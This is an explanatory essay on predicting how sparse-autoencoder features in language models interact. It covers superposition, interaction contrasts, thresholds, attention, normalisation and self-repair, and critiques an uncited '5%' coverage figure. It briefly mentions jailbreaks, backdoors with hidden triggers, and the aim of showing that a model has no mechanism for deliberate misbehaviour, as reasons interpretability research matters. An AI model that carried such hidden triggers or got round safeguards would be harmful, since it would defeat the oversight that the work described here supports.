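# Predicting what a model will do when its features combine

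## Features, interactions and what a prediction would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the mechanisms by which a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Developers set up the training process, but training produces the mechanisms, so no design document describes them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

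Much of what researchers have learned concerns single parts of a network. They can often say what one part represents and show what happens when they switch it off or turn it up. But a language model uses many parts at once, and a new input can activate a combination that nobody has studied. How well can researchers predict what a combination will do from what they know about each part?

### Activations and features

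A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to predict the next token. People can't interpret the raw numbers just by looking at them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to put activations into words and a second to turn the words back into activations. In the older approach, researchers split the activation into parts and study those.

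A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for something, such as a topic, a language or a grammatical role. An activation is a list of numbers, one from each neuron. A direction is a fixed pattern across that whole list, and an activation can contain more or less of it. Researchers look for directions because individual neurons are poor units of analysis, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

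In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on errors in computer code. The misspelt variable name "rihgt" activated the code-error feature in three programming languages, but the same misspelling in an English sentence did not.

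Written out, the idea is that an activation x is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Most f values are zero on any given token.

There is no settled definition of which directions count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. They also stated that the approach assumes decomposability, which means that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the other features. This assumption covers only meaning, so a feature could mean the same thing in every context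 and still have quite different effects in each.

### Superposition and dictionaries

A list of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Networks appear to use this room to store more features than there are dimensions. This is called superposition, and it means that the features' directions overlap.

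Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training tiny networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other because neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie only 72 degrees apart, so a full-strength signal for one feature also registers at about 0.31 of full strength along each neighbour's direction. This interference is tolerable as long as the features seldom occur together.

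According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common and important features tend to get directions with less overlap, while rare features share directions. If so, the overlap is worst among features whose combinations a tester is least likely to see.

Superposition hides features, because no single neuron corresponds to them. Researchers recover them by building a dictionary, the full set of features that a method has extracted from a model. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. The encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training penalises the SAE for failing to reproduce the original activation and for using too much feature activity, so it learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from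 a large dictionary.

The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It was far from a complete inventory of the model's features. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature captured. About 65% of the largest SAE's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Although Claude could list every London borough, the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

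### Removing a feature and adding one

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. Finding out what it does takes an intervention.

Ablating a feature means removing its contribution to see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which is Sacramento. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence called for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, ablating the California feature had little effect. Even a single feature's effect therefore depends on what the model is computing at the time.

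Steering instead changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations. When the same researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They had labelled the feature using only texts on which it was active, and they steered on a prompt where it was inactive. The label therefore served as a prediction of what steering would do before anyone had tested it, though only for one feature at a time.

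### The two-by-two contrast

Adding up the effects of single features may not predict their combined effect on behaviour, even though the SAE's decoder adds the features themselves. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) explain in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that later layers can make the effects of two features reinforce, suppress or depend on each other. Testing whether the effects add up requires comparing the features' combined effect with their separate effects.

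Measuring how two features, A and B, interact takes four runs of the model on the same prompt. A number, g, measures the behaviour of interest. In a hypothetical example, A represents French text, B represents formal letters, and g is the score the model gives to "Madame" as the next word.

| | B removed | B kept |
|---|---|---|
| **A removed** | 1 | 2 |
| **A kept** | 3 | 7 |

Keeping A alone raises the score from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. Keeping B alone has an effect of 1. An additive model, meaning a prediction that sums the single effects and has no interaction terms, gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for both together. The true score is 7. The interaction is the difference:

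I = g(both) − g(A only) − g(B only) + g(neither) = 7 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 3

I is also the amount by which B's presence changes the effect of A. Feature A adds 2 points without B and 5 points with it, so I is 3. If I is zero, A has the same effect whether or not B is present. If the score with both features had been 3, I would be −1, and B would add nothing once A was present.

The definition extends to larger groups. The interaction among three features A, B and C is the contrast for A and B with C kept, minus the same contrast with C removed. Measuring it takes eight runs, and each further feature doubles that number. Researchers call the size of the group the order of the interaction, so a pair is second order and a triple is third order.

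The value of I depends partly on the background, meaning the other features kept while the researcher varies A and B. Ma and colleagues average the signed contrast over many backgrounds. If the interaction between A and B is +3 when C is present and −3 when C is absent, it averages to zero for the pair and appears only as a third-order interaction among A, B and C.

The other choice is the scale of g. Two features can interact on one scale but not on another, so a claim that they interact is incomplete unless it names the measure. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds of a word that starts at even odds. They do not interact on the log-odds scale. But the word's probability rises from 50% to 88% with either feature alone and to 98% with both, which is an interaction of −0.28 on the probability scale.

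Software engineers encountered a similar problem much earlier and gave it almost the same name, though they use "feature" to mean a function of a product. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the standard example of a telephone system with call forwarding and call waiting. Separate teams develop the two features, and each feature works in its own tests, but when the line is busy both try to handle the same call.

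### Three things called composition

Researchers use "composition" to mean at least three different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In interpretability, "composition" often refers to features that are active together inside a model. Olah (2023) set out this usage in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. In the example, a network has to represent sixteen coloured shapes, made from four colours and four shapes. It could give each coloured shape its own neuron. It could use eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and represent a red square by activating the red neuron and the square neuron. Or it could use four neurons and give each coloured shape an arbitrary on-off pattern, since four neurons have sixteen possible patterns. Olah calls the eight-neuron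 code composition and the four-neuron code superposition.

Letting features combine freely limits how many a network can represent. If any feature may occur with any other, m on-off neurons can represent only m features. If features never occur together, the same neurons can represent a number that grows exponentially with m, though reading them back takes a nonlinear step. Real networks can fall between these extremes because only a few features are active at a time, which leaves unused patterns to represent other features.

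Olah cares about composition because it makes a network tractable, since a person can learn the four colours and four shapes without studying all sixteen pairs. This works for understanding what an activation represents, but not necessarily for predicting what the model does with it. Someone who can read "red" and "square" off an activation knows that it represents a red square, but may not know how the later layers treat red squares. The two-by-two contrast measures what this reading leaves out.

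Composition can also mean combining concepts in an input. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, use the example of a model that has seen "black dog" and "white cat" in training and now has to handle "black cat". They distinguish concepts from features because a concept such as Spanish may correspond to a set of feature directions. This usage differs in practice from the first, where a researcher running an ablation experiment decides which features stay and can create states that no text would produce. With a new input, the model's own earlier layers determine which features become active, so a prediction has to get that right as well.

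The third usage concerns abilities and dispositions that appear through training. Training changes the weights, so a dictionary made beforehand may lack the features that matter afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that further training on a narrower task mostly strengthens mechanisms a model already has, which would make forecasting easier. They also cite evidence that some new abilities arrive in fairly abrupt stages. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards nearer-term safety work.

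### What counts as a prediction

Sharkey and colleagues want predictions about untested situations because a developer can run only a finite set of tests, and some behaviour may appear only in circumstances that no tester foresaw. Their examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and backdoors, where a hidden trigger switches on unwanted behaviour. They consider prediction harder than monitoring a model as it runs, but also more desirable.

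The most ambitious form they discuss is a claim that the model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. A more modest one would list all of the model's components, find none related to bioweapons, and conclude that the model probably cannot explain how to make them. Combinations of features are a problem for this argument. Templeton and colleagues note that a model can represent something without a dedicated feature for it. For example, a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Similarly, several components that are innocuous individually could amount to something alarming when they are active together. Checking the components one by one would miss this, and there are far more possible combinations to check than components.

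A statement predicts novel behaviour only if someone makes it before testing the combination and some possible result would contradict it. In the "Madame" example, anyone who had measured the first three scores could have predicted 4 for the last one, and the actual score of 7 refutes that prediction. Someone who sees the 7 first could explain it by noting that formal French letters often open with "Madame", but that explanation would fit a 5 or a 9 just as well. Predicting only that the two features will interact somehow is not very useful either, because almost any result would confirm it.

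Combinations also differ in how new they are. Ma and colleagues took sixteen active features per prompt, measured the model's response to 384 random subsets of them (which they call coalitions), fitted their predictor to 256 and tested it on the other 128. Although the test subsets were new to the predictor, it had already seen the pairs of features in them, because under their sampling any two features appear together in about a quarter of the subsets. Lu and colleagues attempt something harder. To forecast which facts a model will get wrong in another language, they compare a direction for the fact, taken from its English wording, with a direction for the language, taken from general text in that language. They rank the combinations by expected difficulty without running any of them, and asking the model the translated questions can then show whether the ranking is wrong.

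## What share of feature interactions is understood

Predicting combinations would be easier if researchers already understood most of the interactions in a model. A commonly repeated estimate is that they understand less than 5%, but this doesn't appear to be based on any measurement. It is also hard to interpret without a definition of which interactions make up the total and what counts as understanding one.

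### Where the 5% figure comes from

Longterm Wiki's *Interpretability Coverage*, a web page about how much of AI models' behaviour researchers can explain, has a table of possible uses of interpretability and the current state of each. The entry for predicting novel behaviours is "Very limited; <5% of compositional interactions understood", with no citation or calculation. The 5% figure isn't marked as an estimate, although the table uses "est." for the share of safety-relevant features that researchers have identified.

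The Longterm Wiki, a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, led by Ozzie Gooen, began in 2025. Language models write its pages, and a percentage without a citation may well be a guess by Claude.

Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a similar figure of less than 5% for the understood share of "frontier model computations" (those of the most capable models of their time). The number appears in the page's summary, takeaways, overview and a table, each time without a derivation. The only link beside it in the table is for a different claim, that Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority.

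The share of a model's computation that researchers understand can differ from the share of feature interactions they understand, because the computation also includes the effects each feature has on its own. If those effects made up most of the computation and researchers understood them well, they could understand most of the computation but hardly any of the interactions.

The project's other estimates don't agree with these or with each other. The page with the claim about interactions also puts coverage of frontier models at 8–12%. EA Crux Project's earlier page, *Interpretability Coverage*, puts the share of computation understood at less than 1%. Neither page gives a method for its estimate. Researchers probably understand only a small part of what happens inside a large model, as those who build the tools acknowledge, but the 5% figure adds no reliable information about how small.

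### All possible pairs

The simplest way to calculate the share is to divide the number of understood pairs by the number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for a dictionary of n features. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features, which makes about 560 trillion pairs. Looking at five per cent of them, or 28 trillion, would take about 890,000 years at one pair a second.

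Even a catalogue of a billion understood pairs would cover less than 0.0002% of the total. By this count the share is practically zero, so "less than 5%" is true but uninformative. The share would be even lower for larger groups, since the same dictionary has about 6.3 × 10²¹ possible triples.

The total also depends on how many features the researchers chose to give the SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The smallest dictionary has about 550 billion pairs of features, and the largest has about a thousand times as many. If someone understood a fixed number of interactions, their share of the total would be about a thousand times smaller with the largest dictionary than with the smallest, even though Claude is the same in both cases.

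About 65% of the features were never active in the researchers' sample of ordinary text, so roughly 88% of the pairs in the dictionary include at least one feature that was inactive throughout the sample. Excluding those pairs reduces the total to about 6.9 × 10¹³.

### Pairs that occur in real text

A narrower count includes only pairs of features that are active on the same token. A token with 100 active features has 4,950 such pairs. A token with 300, slightly more than the average for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, has 44,850. Ten million tokens with 300 active features each could contain at most 4.5 × 10¹¹ different pairs, which is less than 0.1% of the pairs in the dictionary.

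The true number would be far lower, because some pairs of features are active together much more often than others. With 300 features active at a time, the average feature that is active at all appears on about one token in 39,000. If features occurred independently, two average ones would be active together about once in 1.5 billion tokens. But features are correlated, so those for California and Los Angeles will often be active together, while two rare features from unrelated subjects may never be.

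This total depends on the choice of text, since novels and computer code would activate different pairs. It also depends on how close together two features must be to count as a pair. Models move information between tokens, so a feature at one token can interact with a feature several tokens later. A 50-token prompt with 100 active features per token has 5,000 feature activations and about 12.5 million pairs of them.

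More seriously, counting only features that are active together misses suppression. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in which features for well-known people switch off features for being unable to answer a question. If one feature always switches off another, the two are never active together, yet their relationship can determine whether the model answers.

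How often two features occur together is also a poor guide to how strongly they interact. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, 2026) added terms for combinations of features to the SAE's decoder, so that "star" and "coffee" together could contribute something that neither contributes alone, such as Starbucks. The learned strengths of these combinations had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together. The strengths apply to rebuilding activations, so they don't directly show effects on behaviour, but they are a reason not to treat frequency as a measure of importance.

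### Pairs weighted by their effect on behaviour

The alternative is to give each pair a weight, w, according to how much its interaction changes what the model does:

share understood = (sum of w over understood pairs) ÷ (sum of w over all pairs)

The earlier counts are special cases of this formula. Setting w to 1 for every pair gives the share of all possible pairs. Setting it to 1 for pairs that occur in a body of text and 0 for the rest gives the share of pairs that occur. Pairs could also be weighted by effect, with w as the average absolute value of the interaction I over a set of prompts, so that opposite effects do not cancel. Ma and colleagues instead square their averaged contrast, which gives large, consistent interactions most of the weight.

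The share of feature interactions that is understood can depend heavily on whether pairs of features are counted equally or weighted by their effect. Suppose that 100 features are active at a token, which makes 4,950 pairs, and that researchers understand 50 of those pairs. If those 50 account for 80% of the total effect of all the pairs at that token, the share understood is about 1% by count and 80% by effect.

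| Pairs in the denominator | Number of pairs | Share understood |
|---|---|---|
| All possible pairs in the dictionary | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | about one in 11 trillion |
| Pairs active at the token | 4,950 | about 1% |
| Pairs active at the token, weighted by effect | 4,950 | 80% |

A real weighted share could be much larger than an unweighted one, because features that are never active together in the chosen text add nothing to the weighted share, even if the model's parameters connect them. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the direct connections between features from the parameters alone and found large ones between features that are never active together in ordinary text, where such connections have no effect. Some evidence also suggests that a minority of features and interactions accounts for most of a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues found that single-feature effects explained most of the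 measured variation in many settings and that adding pairs explained some of the rest. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove nine-tenths of the parts of their explanations and lose only about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Neither result gives the percentage of feature interactions that is understood. Ma and colleagues fitted the strength of the interaction between each pair of features to measurements of the model's behaviour, which can make predictions more accurate without explaining why the features interact.

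A weighted share also holds only for the behaviour and prompts used to calculate it. Rare combinations have almost no weight in everyday text, so the share could be high even if the combination that makes a jailbreak work were unknown. A strong connection between two features that are never active together in everyday text can still cause harm if an unusual prompt activates both. Predicting untested combinations would therefore require a separate share for unusual prompts, where the weights could be very different.

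### When a pair counts as understood

The calculation also requires deciding which pairs researchers understand. The weakest standard would be that both features have labels, though a label can be misleading even for one feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* named its Golden Gate Bridge feature after the texts that activated it most strongly, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text is not about the bridge. An explanation of an interaction that relies on two such labels could start from a wrong description of either feature.

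Arithmetic is a good test of labels because researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on examples from text. For instance, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The sum 36 + 59 fits both labels, so researchers need a case like 32 + 53, which fits only the wrong label, to tell them apart.

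Even a correct label may not be enough to predict the result of an experiment. For the sum 36 + 59, the same researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. It was as if the model had added the final 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

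A pair could therefore reasonably count as understood if someone who knew only the descriptions of the two features could predict the direction and rough size of their interaction on new prompts. They would also have to do better than the additive model, which always predicts an interaction of zero. Otherwise, the share could be far too high, because if most pairs barely interact, someone who knew nothing about the model could answer "no interaction" every time and nearly always be right. Weighting by effect largely removes this problem, because a pair that does not interact has no weight.

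Researchers could estimate the share from a random sample rather than testing trillions of pairs. If the true share were 5%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of it. Drawing a sample weighted by effect is harder because it requires some measurement of the effects first. No study of this kind seems to exist for either version of the 5% claim.

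### What researchers have measured

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the closest published figure to a share of feature interactions understood.

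That quarter is a share of prompts, not of feature interactions. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they note that the share is difficult to quantify precisely. Even in the successful cases, they write, their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic estimated that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort to analyze.

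Other measurements concern the tools. To draw the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model, in which features stand in for some of the original model's components. For a small research model with 18 layers, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. But it measured only whether the outputs matched, and two models can produce the same output through different computations.

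Reconstruction error measures how much of a model's internal activity the features fail to reproduce. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest set of features, with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token, had an error of 21.7%. For the research model, a set of 10 million features with 88 active had an error of about 11.5%. The missing activity can interact with the features in the set. Even if the error were zero, we still wouldn't know what later layers do with the features. When Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs, they found that good reconstruction and additive effects were different properties.

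A method can also fail completely on some prompts without this being visible in its average error. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and it refused. In the graph for this prompt, almost everything on the scrambled words was reconstruction error, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that the prompt was unlike typical text, so their features probably represented it badly.

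Only one of these measurements deals with pairs of features directly. Ameisen and colleagues used the graph to score how much one feature should influence a later one, then ablated the first feature and measured the change in the second. The scores and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they ranked the pairs identically. This is good evidence that the graphs identify real influences. However, the test shows only whether removing one feature weakens another, which is not an interaction in the sense of the two-by-two contrast.

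### Features that researchers have not extracted

All these counts cover only features that researchers have found. Templeton and colleagues found features for about 60% of the London boroughs, a share that is easy to check because there is a full list of boroughs. No such list exists for most of what a model represents. In a July 2024 passage that Longterm Wiki quotes, Olah wrote that researchers were probably extracting only a small fraction of the features. He called the enormous number of rare features still out of reach a kind of "neural network dark matter".

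Missing features reduce the coverage of combinations faster than the coverage of single features. If a dictionary contains a share p of a model's features, it contains both features in only about p² of the pairs. A dictionary with features for 60% of the boroughs would let a researcher study about 36% of the pairs of boroughs and 22% of the triples. Longterm Wiki estimates that researchers have catalogued about 10% of the concepts in frontier models. If that were right, they would have both features for only about 1% of all pairs, so the share of pairs they understand would be well below 5% even if they understood every pair they could study.

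The loss could be much smaller if interactions are weighted by their effect on ordinary text and the missing features are mostly rare, as Olah suggests. It would be greater for unusual prompts, which are more likely to activate rare features. Researchers cannot include an unextracted feature in the pairs they test, so its interactions would show up only as errors in predictions about the features they do test.

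## Why single-feature effects do not add up

The effects of single features would add up exactly if the rest of the model were affine, meaning that it only multiplied numbers by fixed weights, summed them and added constants. Ma and colleagues prove this for features at the same layer and token. So when the effects of such features do not add up, at least one later step is not affine.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the two-by-two contrast when the later computation is smooth:

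I = δ_A · H δ_B

Here δ_A and δ_B are the changes that A and B make to the activation, and H is the average curvature of the later computation across the four runs. An affine computation has no curvature, so the interaction I is zero. Otherwise, the interaction tends to grow with the size of both changes.

The same researchers measured interactions in 129 small programs that others had compiled into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In 99 of the programs, every interaction was practically zero. The compiler keeps variables much more separate than they are in trained models. It gives each variable its own directions, at right angles to the rest, and each step reads only the variables it needs.

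### Thresholds

Each layer of a language model contains neurons, which add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron computes

ReLU(0.6a + 0.6b − 1)

where a and b are the strengths of features A and B, each either 0 or 1. With one feature active, the sum is −0.4 and the neuron outputs 0. With both active, it outputs 0.2. Anyone who tested the features separately would conclude that neither affects this neuron.

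The interaction depends on the neuron's constant as well as on the features:

| Constant | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

Even someone who knows A and B perfectly therefore can't predict what they do together without also knowing the neuron's weights, its constant, and the other features that feed it. For example, if a feature C adds 1 to the sum, it cancels the constant of −1, and A and B then add normally. The interaction between A and B is 0.2 without C and 0 with it, so the third-order interaction among A, B and C is −0.2.

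Many newer models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the results. All four models studied in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) use them. In the Llama version, the function turns its input g into g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). If feature A contributes 2 to g, feature B contributes 1 to the other sum and nothing else contributes to either, the neuron outputs about 1.76 when both features are present and 0 when either is missing.

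A model needs these interactions to respond to A and B together with anything other than the sum of its responses to each.

### Attention

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head, one of many units in a layer that do this, computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can attend to. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score. Since queries and keys are both weighted sums of features, the score is a sum of products (leaving aside constants, word positions and normalisation):

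score = sum over all i and j of fᵢ × gⱼ × mᵢⱼ

Here, fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, gⱼ is the strength of feature j at the other token, and mᵢⱼ is a number that depends on the head's weights and the two features' directions. If either feature is absent, the term for that pair is zero.

The head then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose there are only two tokens and their scores are equal, so each gets 50%. If a query feature and a key feature together add 3 to one token's score, that token's share rises to 95%, but either feature alone leaves it at 50%.

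*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how a model answers "small" when asked for the opposite of "large". Five key–query pairs carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer. Bracket-related features at the last token mainly drove the queries, while features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys. The effect of the "large" features therefore depended on features at a different token.

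To produce its output, the head also multiplies each token's share of attention by the information it copies from that token. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) notes that a feature's contribution to the copied information is proportional to the feature's strength. A query feature, a key feature and a copied feature can therefore form a third-order interaction.

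Softmax can also hide a feature's importance. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Blocking either one leaves the output unchanged because the other token's share rises to 100%, but blocking both removes the information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases a small change to one score has almost no effect on the output, even if the output is sensitive to the shares.

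Calculating mᵢⱼ requires the head's weights, not just knowledge of what the two features represent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to calculate it for every pair of features in a dictionary. But the share of attention also depends on the other tokens in the prompt, and its effect on behaviour depends on what the head copies and how later layers use it.

### Normalisation

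Before each attention step and each set of neurons, most language models divide the activation by a measure of its overall size. When one feature grows, this division shrinks all the others.

Suppose feature A contributes 3 to an activation and everything else contributes 4 at a right angle to it. The activation's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by the length reduces A's contribution to 0.6. If feature B then adds 12 at a right angle to both, the length becomes 13 and A's contribution falls to 0.23, even though the directions of A and B do not overlap.

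In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much changes in LayerNorm's scale matter in OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Small. They first estimated each attention head's direct effect on the output with the scale held fixed, a common shortcut in interpretability. Then they recomputed it by subtracting the head's contribution and letting the scale change. The two results differed by an average of 49% of the size of the effect. After they retrained the model to work with a constant scale, the difference was zero, because the final step was then affine.

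Removing normalisation from four sizes of GPT-2 reduced accuracy only slightly on most text. However, it did not make a gradient-based method for estimating effects through the whole network significantly more accurate, which suggests that most of the method's errors came from other nonlinear steps. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.

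Knowing A and B perfectly would not remove this surprise, because the scale depends on the whole activation, including any part that the dictionary misses. But anyone who has the whole activation can calculate the new scale without the weights of later layers, which they need only to work out how the rescaled features change behaviour.

### Self-repair

Removing part of a model often does less damage than expected because later parts partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. The standard example is GPT-2 Small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, help produce the right name.

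In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers reduced it only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

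The effect of removing a group of heads can change sign depending on which other heads are present. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, of which 26 belong to the known circuit for this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the other 118 lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. Removing all 144 heads therefore left a higher margin than removing only the 26.

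In 2024, Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traced part of this compensation to normalisation. Removing a head can shrink the final activation, and dividing by the smaller size amplifies what is left. More recent results suggest normalisation plays a smaller role. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. In the models Ahmad and colleagues studied, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

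Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are already active before anyone removes anything. Suppose an early component C adds 3 to a score but also causes a later component R to subtract 2, so that the score is 1. Removing C removes both effects, so the score falls by only 1, to 0. A researcher would conclude that C contributes 1, although its direct contribution is 3. Removing R alone raises the score to 3, and removing both gives 0, so the interaction is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2. Every step is affine, but the effects do not add up because C and R are in different layers and C changes what R does.

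To test this idea, the researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for the answer, and they weakened or reversed that signal in steps. Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas a part that switched on only after damage would stay flat at first and then respond. Of these 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well.

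This kind of opposition also occurs in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it does not explain GPT-2's backup heads.

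The difference between steady opposition and a dormant backup matters for prediction. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part when researchers measure each part separately in the intact model. Evidence from GPT-2 Small is mixed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, one backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and another went from harming the answer to helping it. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before.

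The weights between C and R can help reveal that one drives the other, which we could not learn just from knowing what each represents. Ahmad and colleagues compared what the signal neurons write with what each later direction reads. The more closely the two aligned, the stronger the response tended to be (rank correlation 0.73). Alignment did not predict whether a direction would oppose or reinforce the signal, and the experiment covered only one task.

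### Overlapping directions

Overlap between feature directions does not by itself stop effects from adding up. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, the feature directions form a pentagon, so a later layer that reads feature A also picks up 0.31 of each neighbour, B and C. Its reading is a + 0.31b + 0.31c, which is still a sum.

A threshold can turn this leakage into an interaction. Suppose a neuron subtracts 0.4 from the reading and applies ReLU. B and C each give a reading of 0.31 alone, so the neuron outputs 0. Together they give 0.62, and the neuron outputs 0.22. The later layers then receive a weak signal for A, although A is absent.

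Overlap and thresholds are likely to occur together because thresholds make superposition useful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a simple case in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly. Without a nonlinear step, any readout misses at least half of the variation in each. The threshold filters out small leaks from one feature into another's readout, but it can fail when several features leak at once.

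Perfect knowledge of the features helps more here, if it includes their directions. Researchers can calculate the leakage between any two features from the angle between them, even if they have never seen the pair together. Lu and colleagues use overlap in this way to forecast errors. Whether the leakage changes the model's behaviour still depends on the weights and thresholds of later layers.

### Features that are the wrong units

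Sometimes effects don't add up because of the SAE's dictionary, which may contain one feature for "blue square" instead of separate features for "blue" and "square". Training encourages this by penalizing total feature strength. If the two directions are at right angles and both features have strength 1, representing them separately takes a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them takes only √2, or about 1.41.

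In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained tiny networks on four features in two sets, like two colours and two shapes. Each input contained one feature from each set. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on these networks mostly learned the combinations. Even when the data was changed so that 75% of inputs contained only a single feature, the SAEs did not reliably learn the original four.

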